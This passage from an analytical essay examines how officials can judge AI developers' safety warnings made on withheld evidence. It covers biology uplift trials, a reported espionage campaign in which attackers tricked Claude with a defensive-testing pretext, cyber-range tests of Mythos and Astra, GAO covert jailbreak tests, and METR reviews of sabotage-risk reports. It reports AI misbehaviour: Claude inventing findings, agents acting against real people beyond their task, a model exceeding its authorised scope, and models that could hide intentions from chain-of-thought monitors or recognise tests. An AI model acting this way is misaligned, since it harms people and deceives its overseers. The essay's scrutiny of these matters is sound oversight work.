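The trial is also limited evidence about current models. Participants mainly used the systems available in June 2025, from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, with GPT-5 added only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Models have improved since, people have had more practice with them, and developers have built tools that handle some of the tasks where the models failed. Models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a newer model might not do. Their weakness in teaching physical technique may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

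Opus 4 was among the models available in the laboratory, so the 2.53-fold improvement on paper and the uncertain 1.4-fold improvement in practice come from roughly the same generation of AI. The gap may persist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a 2026 study in which AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. But Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives. His case fits their point that a determined individual differs from the average volunteer, but he made explosives rather than a virus.

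Developers have since made more careful comparisons, and the results have become harder to summarise. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom were at Amazon when they did the research, gave one group a model from the start, had a second write a plan without AI and then revise it with AI, and had a third work without AI throughout. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In every field tested, the models sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, so an official who had seen only those answers would have expected more benefit than the researchers found. They confirmed a meaningful benefit only for radiological weapons.

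Reflection used a different baseline in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested whether Beam helped a novice more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. This is a sensible way to measure the extra danger of releasing Beam, but it does not show how dangerous either model is compared with having no AI. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release could pass this test while the total risk kept growing. Reflection also acknowledged that its trial was small and done without a laboratory, and that the results were not statistically significant.

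Amodei's description of the models of 2023 has held up well, since neither RAND's trial nor OpenAI's found that they made a large difference. His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and Hong's trial ended four weeks into that period. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether AI now fills in "all the missing pieces". The critics were right about the method, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all later compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. But the early null results were poor grounds for lasting reassurance. *How to solve AI biosecurity* notes that a group of academic and industry researchers concluded in December 2024 that current models posed no immediate risk, and that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its own "high risk" level.

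### Espionage: the GTG-1002 report

The biology dispute was about what someone might do with AI, but in November 2025 Anthropic said that someone had already used it for a large cyberattack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that the company had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed the Chinese state sponsored. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises Anthropic's main claims. Anthropic said that the attackers had tricked Claude into believing it was running defensive tests for a security company. It also said that they had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work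 by itself.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security specialists were sceptical. They complained most about the lack of technical indicators, which are traces of an intrusion such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the digital fingerprints of their files. Security companies normally publish these so that others can search their own systems for the same attackers. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a post on a company blog, criticised Anthropic for releasing no addresses, domains, file fingerprints, sample commands or logs.

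Such indicators would have been useful but could have confirmed only part of Anthropic's account. If another company had found the same addresses in its records, outsiders would have known that the campaign was real and had reached beyond Anthropic's systems. They still could not have checked the 80 to 90% figure, because the records of what the attackers typed and what Claude did were on Anthropic's servers. Confirming the link to the Chinese state would have required further evidence, possibly from intelligence agencies.

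Anthropic may also have had few of the usual indicators to publish. According to its full report, the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so they left little custom malware to fingerprint. The company could also have had good reasons to protect its victims or to avoid telling the attackers which of their accounts it had identified. But it could still have explained how it calculated the percentage. The figure for the same campaign could differ greatly depending on whether it was a share of requests, working hours or important decisions. For example, an ordinary scanning program can send nearly all the requests in an attack while a human makes every important decision.

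The report included evidence against its most dramatic interpretation. Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power would probably have left this out. Soon after publication, Anthropic also corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The two rates could differ by a factor of several hundred, and a reader without access to the logs could not have found the mistake.

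Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had already responded to the claim on X, warning that AI would destroy us unless the country immediately made regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Murphy that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. LeCun said they were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

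LeCun's reply made one claim about evidence and another about motive, and proving either would not have proved the other. Anthropic could have both wanted stricter rules and caught real spies. Meta had released open models and would have lost from the rules he feared. Murphy was not persuaded, and in September 2026 Axios quoted him saying AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first".

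No independent party seems to have publicly confirmed the 80 to 90% figure or China's role. Anthropic has continued to publish reports on misuse, and a malware reference library links the September 2026 report to 37 labelled groups. That makes it less likely that GTG-1002 was an isolated case. But Anthropic assigned the labels itself, so the longer list mostly adds evidence from the same source.

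### Software flaws: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, report that the company called the model "strikingly capable" and said it could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected customers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did.

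Anthropic kept secret most of the flaws it had found, since attackers could have used any that software makers had not yet repaired. This kind of secrecy should end by itself once software makers issue patches, because the details are then much less dangerous and outsiders can study what the model found. Until then, a developer can publish a hash commitment so that it can later show it already had the finding.

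Some industry experts asked whether calling a model too powerful to release was a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a technology investor, former White House adviser on AI and one of Anthropic's best-known critics, said that whenever the company frightened people one had to ask, "Is this a tactic?" This time, he thought the danger was "more on the real side". He argued that models were getting better at writing code, so they should also get better at finding mistakes in code, and then at combining several mistakes into a working attack. This argument did not rely on any secret finding, and anyone could use published models to check whether their coding was improving.

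Sacks' agreement was stronger evidence than an ally's would have been, because someone who usually dismisses a company's warnings is unlikely to endorse one unless he finds it convincing. But he only judged the warning plausible and offered no independent test of the model.

UK AISI tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models, which were already improving quickly. It said Mythos could exploit systems with a "weak security posture". This supports the claim that the model was unusually capable, but doesn't show that it could defeat well-defended systems. The unnamed official's statement in June that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems provided some further support from a user outside the company, though nobody could check the details. Senator Warner's claim that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems went much further than either account.

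Patches provide a better check than any of these statements. A patch shows that a flaw existed, and an outsider can examine it to judge how serious the flaw was, but it does not show how many false leads the model produced for each real flaw or how much engineers helped it. If two models each found 100 real flaws, one in 120 reports and the other in 10,000, the published patches would look the same. But software makers would have to investigate 9,900 false alarms from the second model, and it would be much less useful to an attacker.

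Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a claim that outsiders could test more easily. He said that Mythos was not a "special model", that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would match it a year to a year and a half later. Saying this would be odd if Anthropic only wanted to make its product seem unique, but it also gave others a reason to join Project Glasswing quickly.

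### Is holding back a product a costly signal?

A company that keeps a valuable model off the market gives up revenue, which could make its warning more believable. But as with Spence's workers, the sacrifice is informative only if a company that was bluffing would be unwilling to make it. A company may also gain from holding a model back, for example by attracting publicity, government contracts or investors.

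Suppose a company would earn $100 million over the next few months from a general release of its model, but would get $40 million in other benefits from holding it back. If the model is dangerous, holding it back also saves the company an expected $80 million in lawsuits and other damage. A company with a dangerous model therefore gains $120 million by waiting and gives up $100 million, so it waits. A company with a harmless model would gain only $40 million by waiting, so it releases. Anyone who sees a model held back can then infer that it is dangerous.

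If the company can sell limited access to selected customers for $70 million, holding back costs it only $30 million in lost sales, less than the $40 million it gains. Even a company with a harmless model would then announce that it was too dangerous to release. These figures are invented, but they show why an official would need to ask how much Anthropic earned from the customers who got access to Mythos, and whether it had enough computing power to serve everyone else. A company that could not have met general demand would have lost very few sales by restricting access.

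If Clark's forecast was right and rivals were only months behind, Mythos was most valuable during those months, so a delay would have been expensive. Anthropic also gave its partners access to the model before attackers could use it, as a company that believed its own warning would want to do. The restricted release is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though much weaker evidence than a complete refusal to sell would have been.

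In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This reason is less flattering than saying a model is too good at hacking, which may attract customers who need to defend their networks. Few customers will want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions, so a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to choose this explanation.

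A model that does not stay within its limits is worth less to customers, so OpenAI probably gave up less by shelving this one than it would have by shelving a reliable one. OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and another incident involving a newly released product could have been extremely damaging. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was worried about the model's behavior, but much weaker evidence that the model could have caused a catastrophe, because concern for the company's reputation could have led to the same decision.

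The cost of a signal also depends on what the company does later. If it delays a model for a few months and then releases it without new safeguards, it has given up only a few months' sales. The delay looks more like a response to a real problem if the company explains what it changed and lets an outsider test the result.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse AI developers of frightening legislators to achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them for their own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A testing requirement that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Developers who publish their models face an additional problem, because they cannot withdraw the copies or monitor how strangers use them.

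Amodei's testimony gives the critics some reason to suspect self-interest. He proposed that every new, more powerful model should have to pass safety tests before release, and he warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models. Rules like these could have been harder on some of Anthropic's competitors than on Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks, then still at the White House, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* demands "actual empirical data" before any regulation of AI in biology, and argues that rules would delay access to advanced capabilities by less than a year because Chinese models would soon catch up.

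Amodei replied to Sacks that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense. He added that the main duties in the California law the company had supported applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. His Senate testimony contains another answer. He said that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, and he asked for tough security requirements that would have applied to his own company.

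Exempting small companies makes a rule look less like an attempt at regulatory capture, but it may also make the rule less effective. If the danger comes from what a model can do, a small company with a very capable model is as dangerous as a large one. To judge whether a proposal is self-serving, a legislator can compare it with the threat its supporters describe. A rule based on a model's measured capabilities would fit the warnings about biology and hacking quite well, but a rule restricting all open models, including weak ones, would not.

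The critics' motives deserve the same scrutiny, since several work for or invest in companies that would have to follow the rules. But even proof that a developer wanted to capture the regulator would not show that its warning was false. A company may have an interest in saying something true, as did the British scientists who wanted an American bomb project.

### How the three disputes turned out

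Anthropic issued all three warnings, so they provide little evidence about how reliable other developers are. Even among these three, the evidence that later came out was much better for biology, where researchers could repeat the comparison with new volunteers, than for espionage, where almost everything depended on one company's logs.

| | Biology | Espionage | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
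| Developer's claim | Models would soon help many more people make biological weapons | Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored campaign | Mythos could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting flaws |
| What it withheld | The methods and results of its 2023 study | Technical indicators, logs and the basis for the percentage | Most of the flaws, and the model itself |
| What sceptics asked for | A comparison with people using only the internet | Indicators that others could search for | Proof that the warning was more than marketing |
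| What came out later | Planning trials with mixed results, and a laboratory trial with no significant difference | A correction to the speed of the attack | UK AISI's test and an unnamed official's account |
| Where the developer was right | Models of 2023 helped only partially, and later ones helped more on paper | Unclear, though it admitted that Claude had invented some findings | Mythos was a clear advance on earlier models |
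| Where the sceptics were right | The internet comparison was necessary, and good plans did not reliably lead to laboratory success | Outsiders could not check the main claims | Restricted sales were a weak signal of danger |
| Still open | Whether 2026 models help novices in a laboratory | Claude's true share of the work and China's role | The number of false leads and the amount of human help |

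## Government tests that publish results and keep the methods secret

In the disputes over Anthropic's warnings, the company that made each claim also held most of the evidence for it. A government tester can separate those roles by running its own tests on a model and publishing what the model did, but not how to repeat it. UK AISI and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, both published findings of this kind in 2026. The American safety institute, CAISI, is part of a system whose rules the White House was still keeping secret that autumn.

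### From a secret test to a public finding

A safety institute can use an ordinary account to test a chatbot that is already on sale, but it needs an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model. The terms affect how early the testers get the model and whether they can switch off its safeguards. The testers choose a task, run it several times and, if possible, give the same task to older models for comparison. They then write a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

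How much the summary can include depends on the subject. In hacking, a score is fairly easy to separate from the method that earned it. An official can learn a good deal from a report that a model took over a simulated network in three out of ten attempts, provided she also knows how well the network was defended, while a criminal learns almost nothing. Separating the result from the method is harder with weapons, because the finding is that particular instructions would work, and a reader who cannot see them has to trust whoever judged them.

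### UK AISI's tests of Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler one, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the other, a model has to attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, from beginning to end. The attack on one range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours.

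Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos had improved on earlier models, because it also includes progress made in the failed attempts.

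An attacker can try again after failing, so a success rate of 30% is less reassuring than an official might think. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the model could already reach.

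The institute also explained why Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Someone who heard only that it had failed the industrial test might have been reassured without good reason.

About a month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With both ranges solved, the institute needed harder tests and was already working on some with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

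In December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Zero Energy run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate.

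| Range | Model | Successful runs | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower, May | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

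Zero Energy is a different task from The Last Ones, so the table does not show a trend from 30% to 100%. The results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the two versions of Mythos differ in ability. If both were equally good at the task, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. The newer version's successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. The clearest comparison is in the December test, where the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and got opposite results.

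UK AISI gave many reasons to interpret that test cautiously. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the public versions behave. Help Net Security lists other reasons. The range's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

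The institute also disclosed that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than the researchers had intended, though still without login details. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But the prediction was presumably about the network as designed, so some of the models' unexpected success may be due to the error. Outsiders cannot tell how much until the institute has run the corrected version.

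Other caveats suggest that the results understate the danger. The researchers said that the model could perform better with a bigger budget or a human guiding it. They also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what the researchers had shared, a claim that readers have to take on trust.

Experts can criticize much of the rest but cannot verify it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how far it gets. The paper also gives the token budget, which limits how much text the model can process and produce in an attempt. An expert can argue from this that the network was too easy or the budget too small, but she cannot confirm that the three successes happened. To repeat the December test, she would also need OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, which the public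 cannot get.

The NCSC showed how officials can use such a finding without exaggerating it. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He advised organisations to patch flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Most of this advice would be sensible even if the institute had overestimated the models, so organisations can follow it without seeing the secret methods.

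### Access that others can withdraw

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute runs its own tasks, which makes it much more useful than a tester that relies on the developer's data, for the reasons given in the calculation above. But it can run them only on the models it receives.

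In September 2026, news reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He said he was confident that it could continue, and that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

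Narayan's announcement did not name every model UK AISI had. So if the institute publishes nothing about a model, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing alarming, found something it cannot describe, or never had the model. A list of the models it received, with dates, would at least show whether it had that model.

The need to keep developers' goodwill could also affect what testers publish. If a safety institute embarrasses a developer, the developer may share its next model later or not at all. UK AISI's reports on Mythos and Astra do not show whether this concern has influenced what it publishes, because a developer may not mind a report that its model is extraordinarily capable. Findings about weak safeguards are better evidence of independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which suggests that it looks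 for problems developers would rather not have.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

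This accident may be more relevant to misalignment than the institute's planned cyber tests, because nobody had asked the agents to do what they did. The institute reported the incident itself, although it was embarrassing. The new precautions included running the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, so the results may underestimate what the models could do with a tool that most attackers would have.

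### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

GAO investigators, who did not need the developers' permission, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for the investigation. The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk.

The investigators chose the four platforms because they were widely used. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about an attack with an explosive device to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid to cause economic harm. The platforms sometimes refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

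The GAO withheld its prompts, the ways it got past the safeguards, and the attack instructions. It also did not say which platform produced which results. Kevin Walsh of the agency said it left out the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

To judge the plans, the investigators consulted experts and visited sites. They found that one plan misplaced roads and another overlooked high walls, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, but still considered the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that they changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. Without the plans, readers cannot tell whether "largely viable" is generous.

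The GAO tested ordinary products with their safeguards on, so its findings complement UK AISI's December results, which show what a model can do without safeguards. The GAO learned what a persistent customer could get, but it could not have tested a model this way before release.

The GAO tested each platform only once. Every test succeeded, which shows that someone could get harmful information from all four products that spring. But one test each is far too few to show how often such attempts succeed or which product is safest. Suppose one platform gave harmful information after three hours in the grid scenario and another after eleven hours in the explosives scenario. The first might have weaker safeguards, or developers might guard less carefully against questions about the grid. Random assignment cannot separate these explanations with so few tests. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that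 there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons between platforms.

Anthropic also objected that the GAO had not compared its results with what someone could do without an AI model, so it had not measured uplift. Critics had made the same objection to Anthropic's own biology study in 2023, and it is a good one in both cases. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed over an internet search was outside the scope of its investigation.

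OpenAI asked how much of each plan had come from ChatGPT. The GAO's investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI argued that the GAO had not consistently said which parts came from which source. The GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That may be true even if the investigators supplied most of the plan, so it doesn't answer OpenAI's question. The GAO could have estimated ChatGPT's share without revealing any of the instructions.

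The secrecy also made the flaws harder to fix. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says the company asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. A developer needs more detail than the public does, and the GAO could provide it privately.

OpenAI reviewed 325 responses from the tests and said three fell short of its policies. When it sent the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra, the model refused the ones that had led to those three responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and the replay covered only old requests, whereas investigators who met new refusals might have found other ways to ask. The number of bad answers an attacker needs also matters more than the failure rate, which was less than 1%. Walsh's view was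 that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work".

Google said that the GAO had tested earlier models, which Google was still improving. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that it considers the paid American accounts the GAO used lower risk than free or foreign ones. Other users may therefore have found it harder to get the same results, although someone planning an attack in the United States could also pay for an account. All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. The GAO released its findings about half a year after the tests, so they may no longer describe what customers can get.

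Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress, and said one of its first hearings would be about AI risks. She wants stronger safeguards before models go on sale, and she wants companies to report illegal activity to the police. She said a terrorist could log on and in less than 12 hours leave with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The GAO was a little more careful. It said the time could vary with the user's experience, and an attack's success would depend on more than the information the platforms supplied. But it also concluded that its investigators could have caused "grave harm" by carrying out the plans.

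The GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private companies' products, not a government programme. Its findings are therefore a reason to hold hearings, but they do not show which remedy would work. To find out, senators would have to ask for repeat tests on current models, with more trials and a comparison group.

### CAISI and the framework nobody could read

The unpublished framework for testing frontier models is part of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026. Gold reported that in October two Democratic senators asked administration officials how much the industry had influenced it. They had some reason to ask, because Tucker (2026) had reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies, which were also offering ideas for keeping their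 federal contracts. Lawmakers were already calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

While the framework is secret, a reader cannot tell how the government decides which models need testing. If it uses benchmarks, there could be good reasons to classify the exact tasks. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them to avoid further scrutiny, and some might teach an attacker something. These reasons mostly don't apply to the kinds of ability the government measures or the score that brings a model under the framework, so it could still publish those. UK AISI has published at least that much about its ranges.

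Whether a model is covered depends on the threshold as well as its score. If the framework covered any model that completed an attack in at least five of ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos, with six, would be covered. With a threshold of nine, it would be exempt. Luck also affects the score when there are only ten attempts. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would score below five in about 38% of tests. A lawmaker who hears only that a model is "not covered" doesn't know whether it was close to the threshold. She also couldn't tell if officials had moved the threshold to spare a particular company.

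In November the Associated Press reported another reason for concern about CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the AP's sources said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

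This could be fairly innocent, since the White House coordinates policy across many agencies and may want urgent test results sooner than the usual channels would deliver them. But an informal arrangement leaves little record of who asked for what, so if an alarming report appeared late or never, outsiders would struggle to find out why. British ministers might also be tempted to interfere, because UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, according to its website.

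American officials have left at least one set of AI test results unpublished. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran a two-day exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. About 40 researchers found 139 ways past the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST had still not published the finished report in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials had withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unnamed sources.

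Officials can distort the public record by blocking some reports, even if they don't change any of the others. Suppose a safety institute tests 20 models and finds six of them dangerous. If officials block half of the alarming reports, the public sees 17 reports, and the share of models found dangerous appears to be 18% instead of 30%. A reader could check every published report without finding a mistake, and would notice the problem only if the institute had also published a list of the tests it had begun.

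## Outside reviewers, hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can support a claim based on unpublished evidence without waiting for a government tester. It can let an outside reviewer read the withheld material and say publicly whether it matters. It can also use cryptography, which requires less trust in people but works for far fewer kinds of claim.

### Reviewers who read the hidden passages

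METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports before their final publication. Two of them were about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so they dealt with misalignment, unlike most of the secret tests described so far. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued both times that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed.

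In summer 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), was based on raw records of the incident, whereas METR's earlier reviews had assessed an argument that the developer had already written.

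| | Opus 4 and 4.1 review | Opus 4.6 review | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The unredacted report, an internal review, and answers to a checklist and follow-up questions | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, their messages, and nine OpenAI researchers |
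| Time | About two months | About three weeks | Six days at OpenAI |
| Payment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Developer's control over the text | Checked it for confidential information and changed nothing | Could redact it or veto publication; METR reworded one minor point | Could redact almost anything that was not already public |
| Main disagreement | Whether the model could hide bad intentions from the tests | The same, and whether Anthropic had shown the limits of the model's abilities | No dispute over the findings stated |

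METR judged Anthropic's redactions by asking how much the company had redacted, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether it had weighed the public's interest fairly, and whether anything redacted affected METR's disagreements with the report. In 2025 it found the redactions justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more compute Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to at least tell readers what kind of information it had supplied on these points, and Anthropic did, but METR could not independently verify the compute estimates.

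The Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages. Anthropic said it had hidden four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that the company could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, but that the hidden text had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

This applies only to the five passages, so a reader could still be missing something important. Anthropic had also answered METR's questions privately, and METR did not review whether the company should have published each answer. Some of the answers led METR to drop objections or treat them as less serious, for reasons a reader cannot always check. In another answer, Anthropic said that its experiments on how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less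 worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

### What a reviewer can add

In the 2025 review, METR found a mistake by asking about something Anthropic had not hidden. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have learned this from the redacted passages, because Anthropic had not known it either.

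METR also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were honest by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. The method is good, but one interview is very little evidence.

In the Opus 4.6 review, METR's first major disagreement with Anthropic was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but a model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being tested. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals.

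The second was about capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were already public in another Anthropic document, so METR didn't need secret access to contribute here, only to read carefully and be willing to object.

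METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Unreleased models have no such record, and officials also have the least other evidence about them.

### When the developer controls publication

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, but METR hoped to end that power in future reviews.

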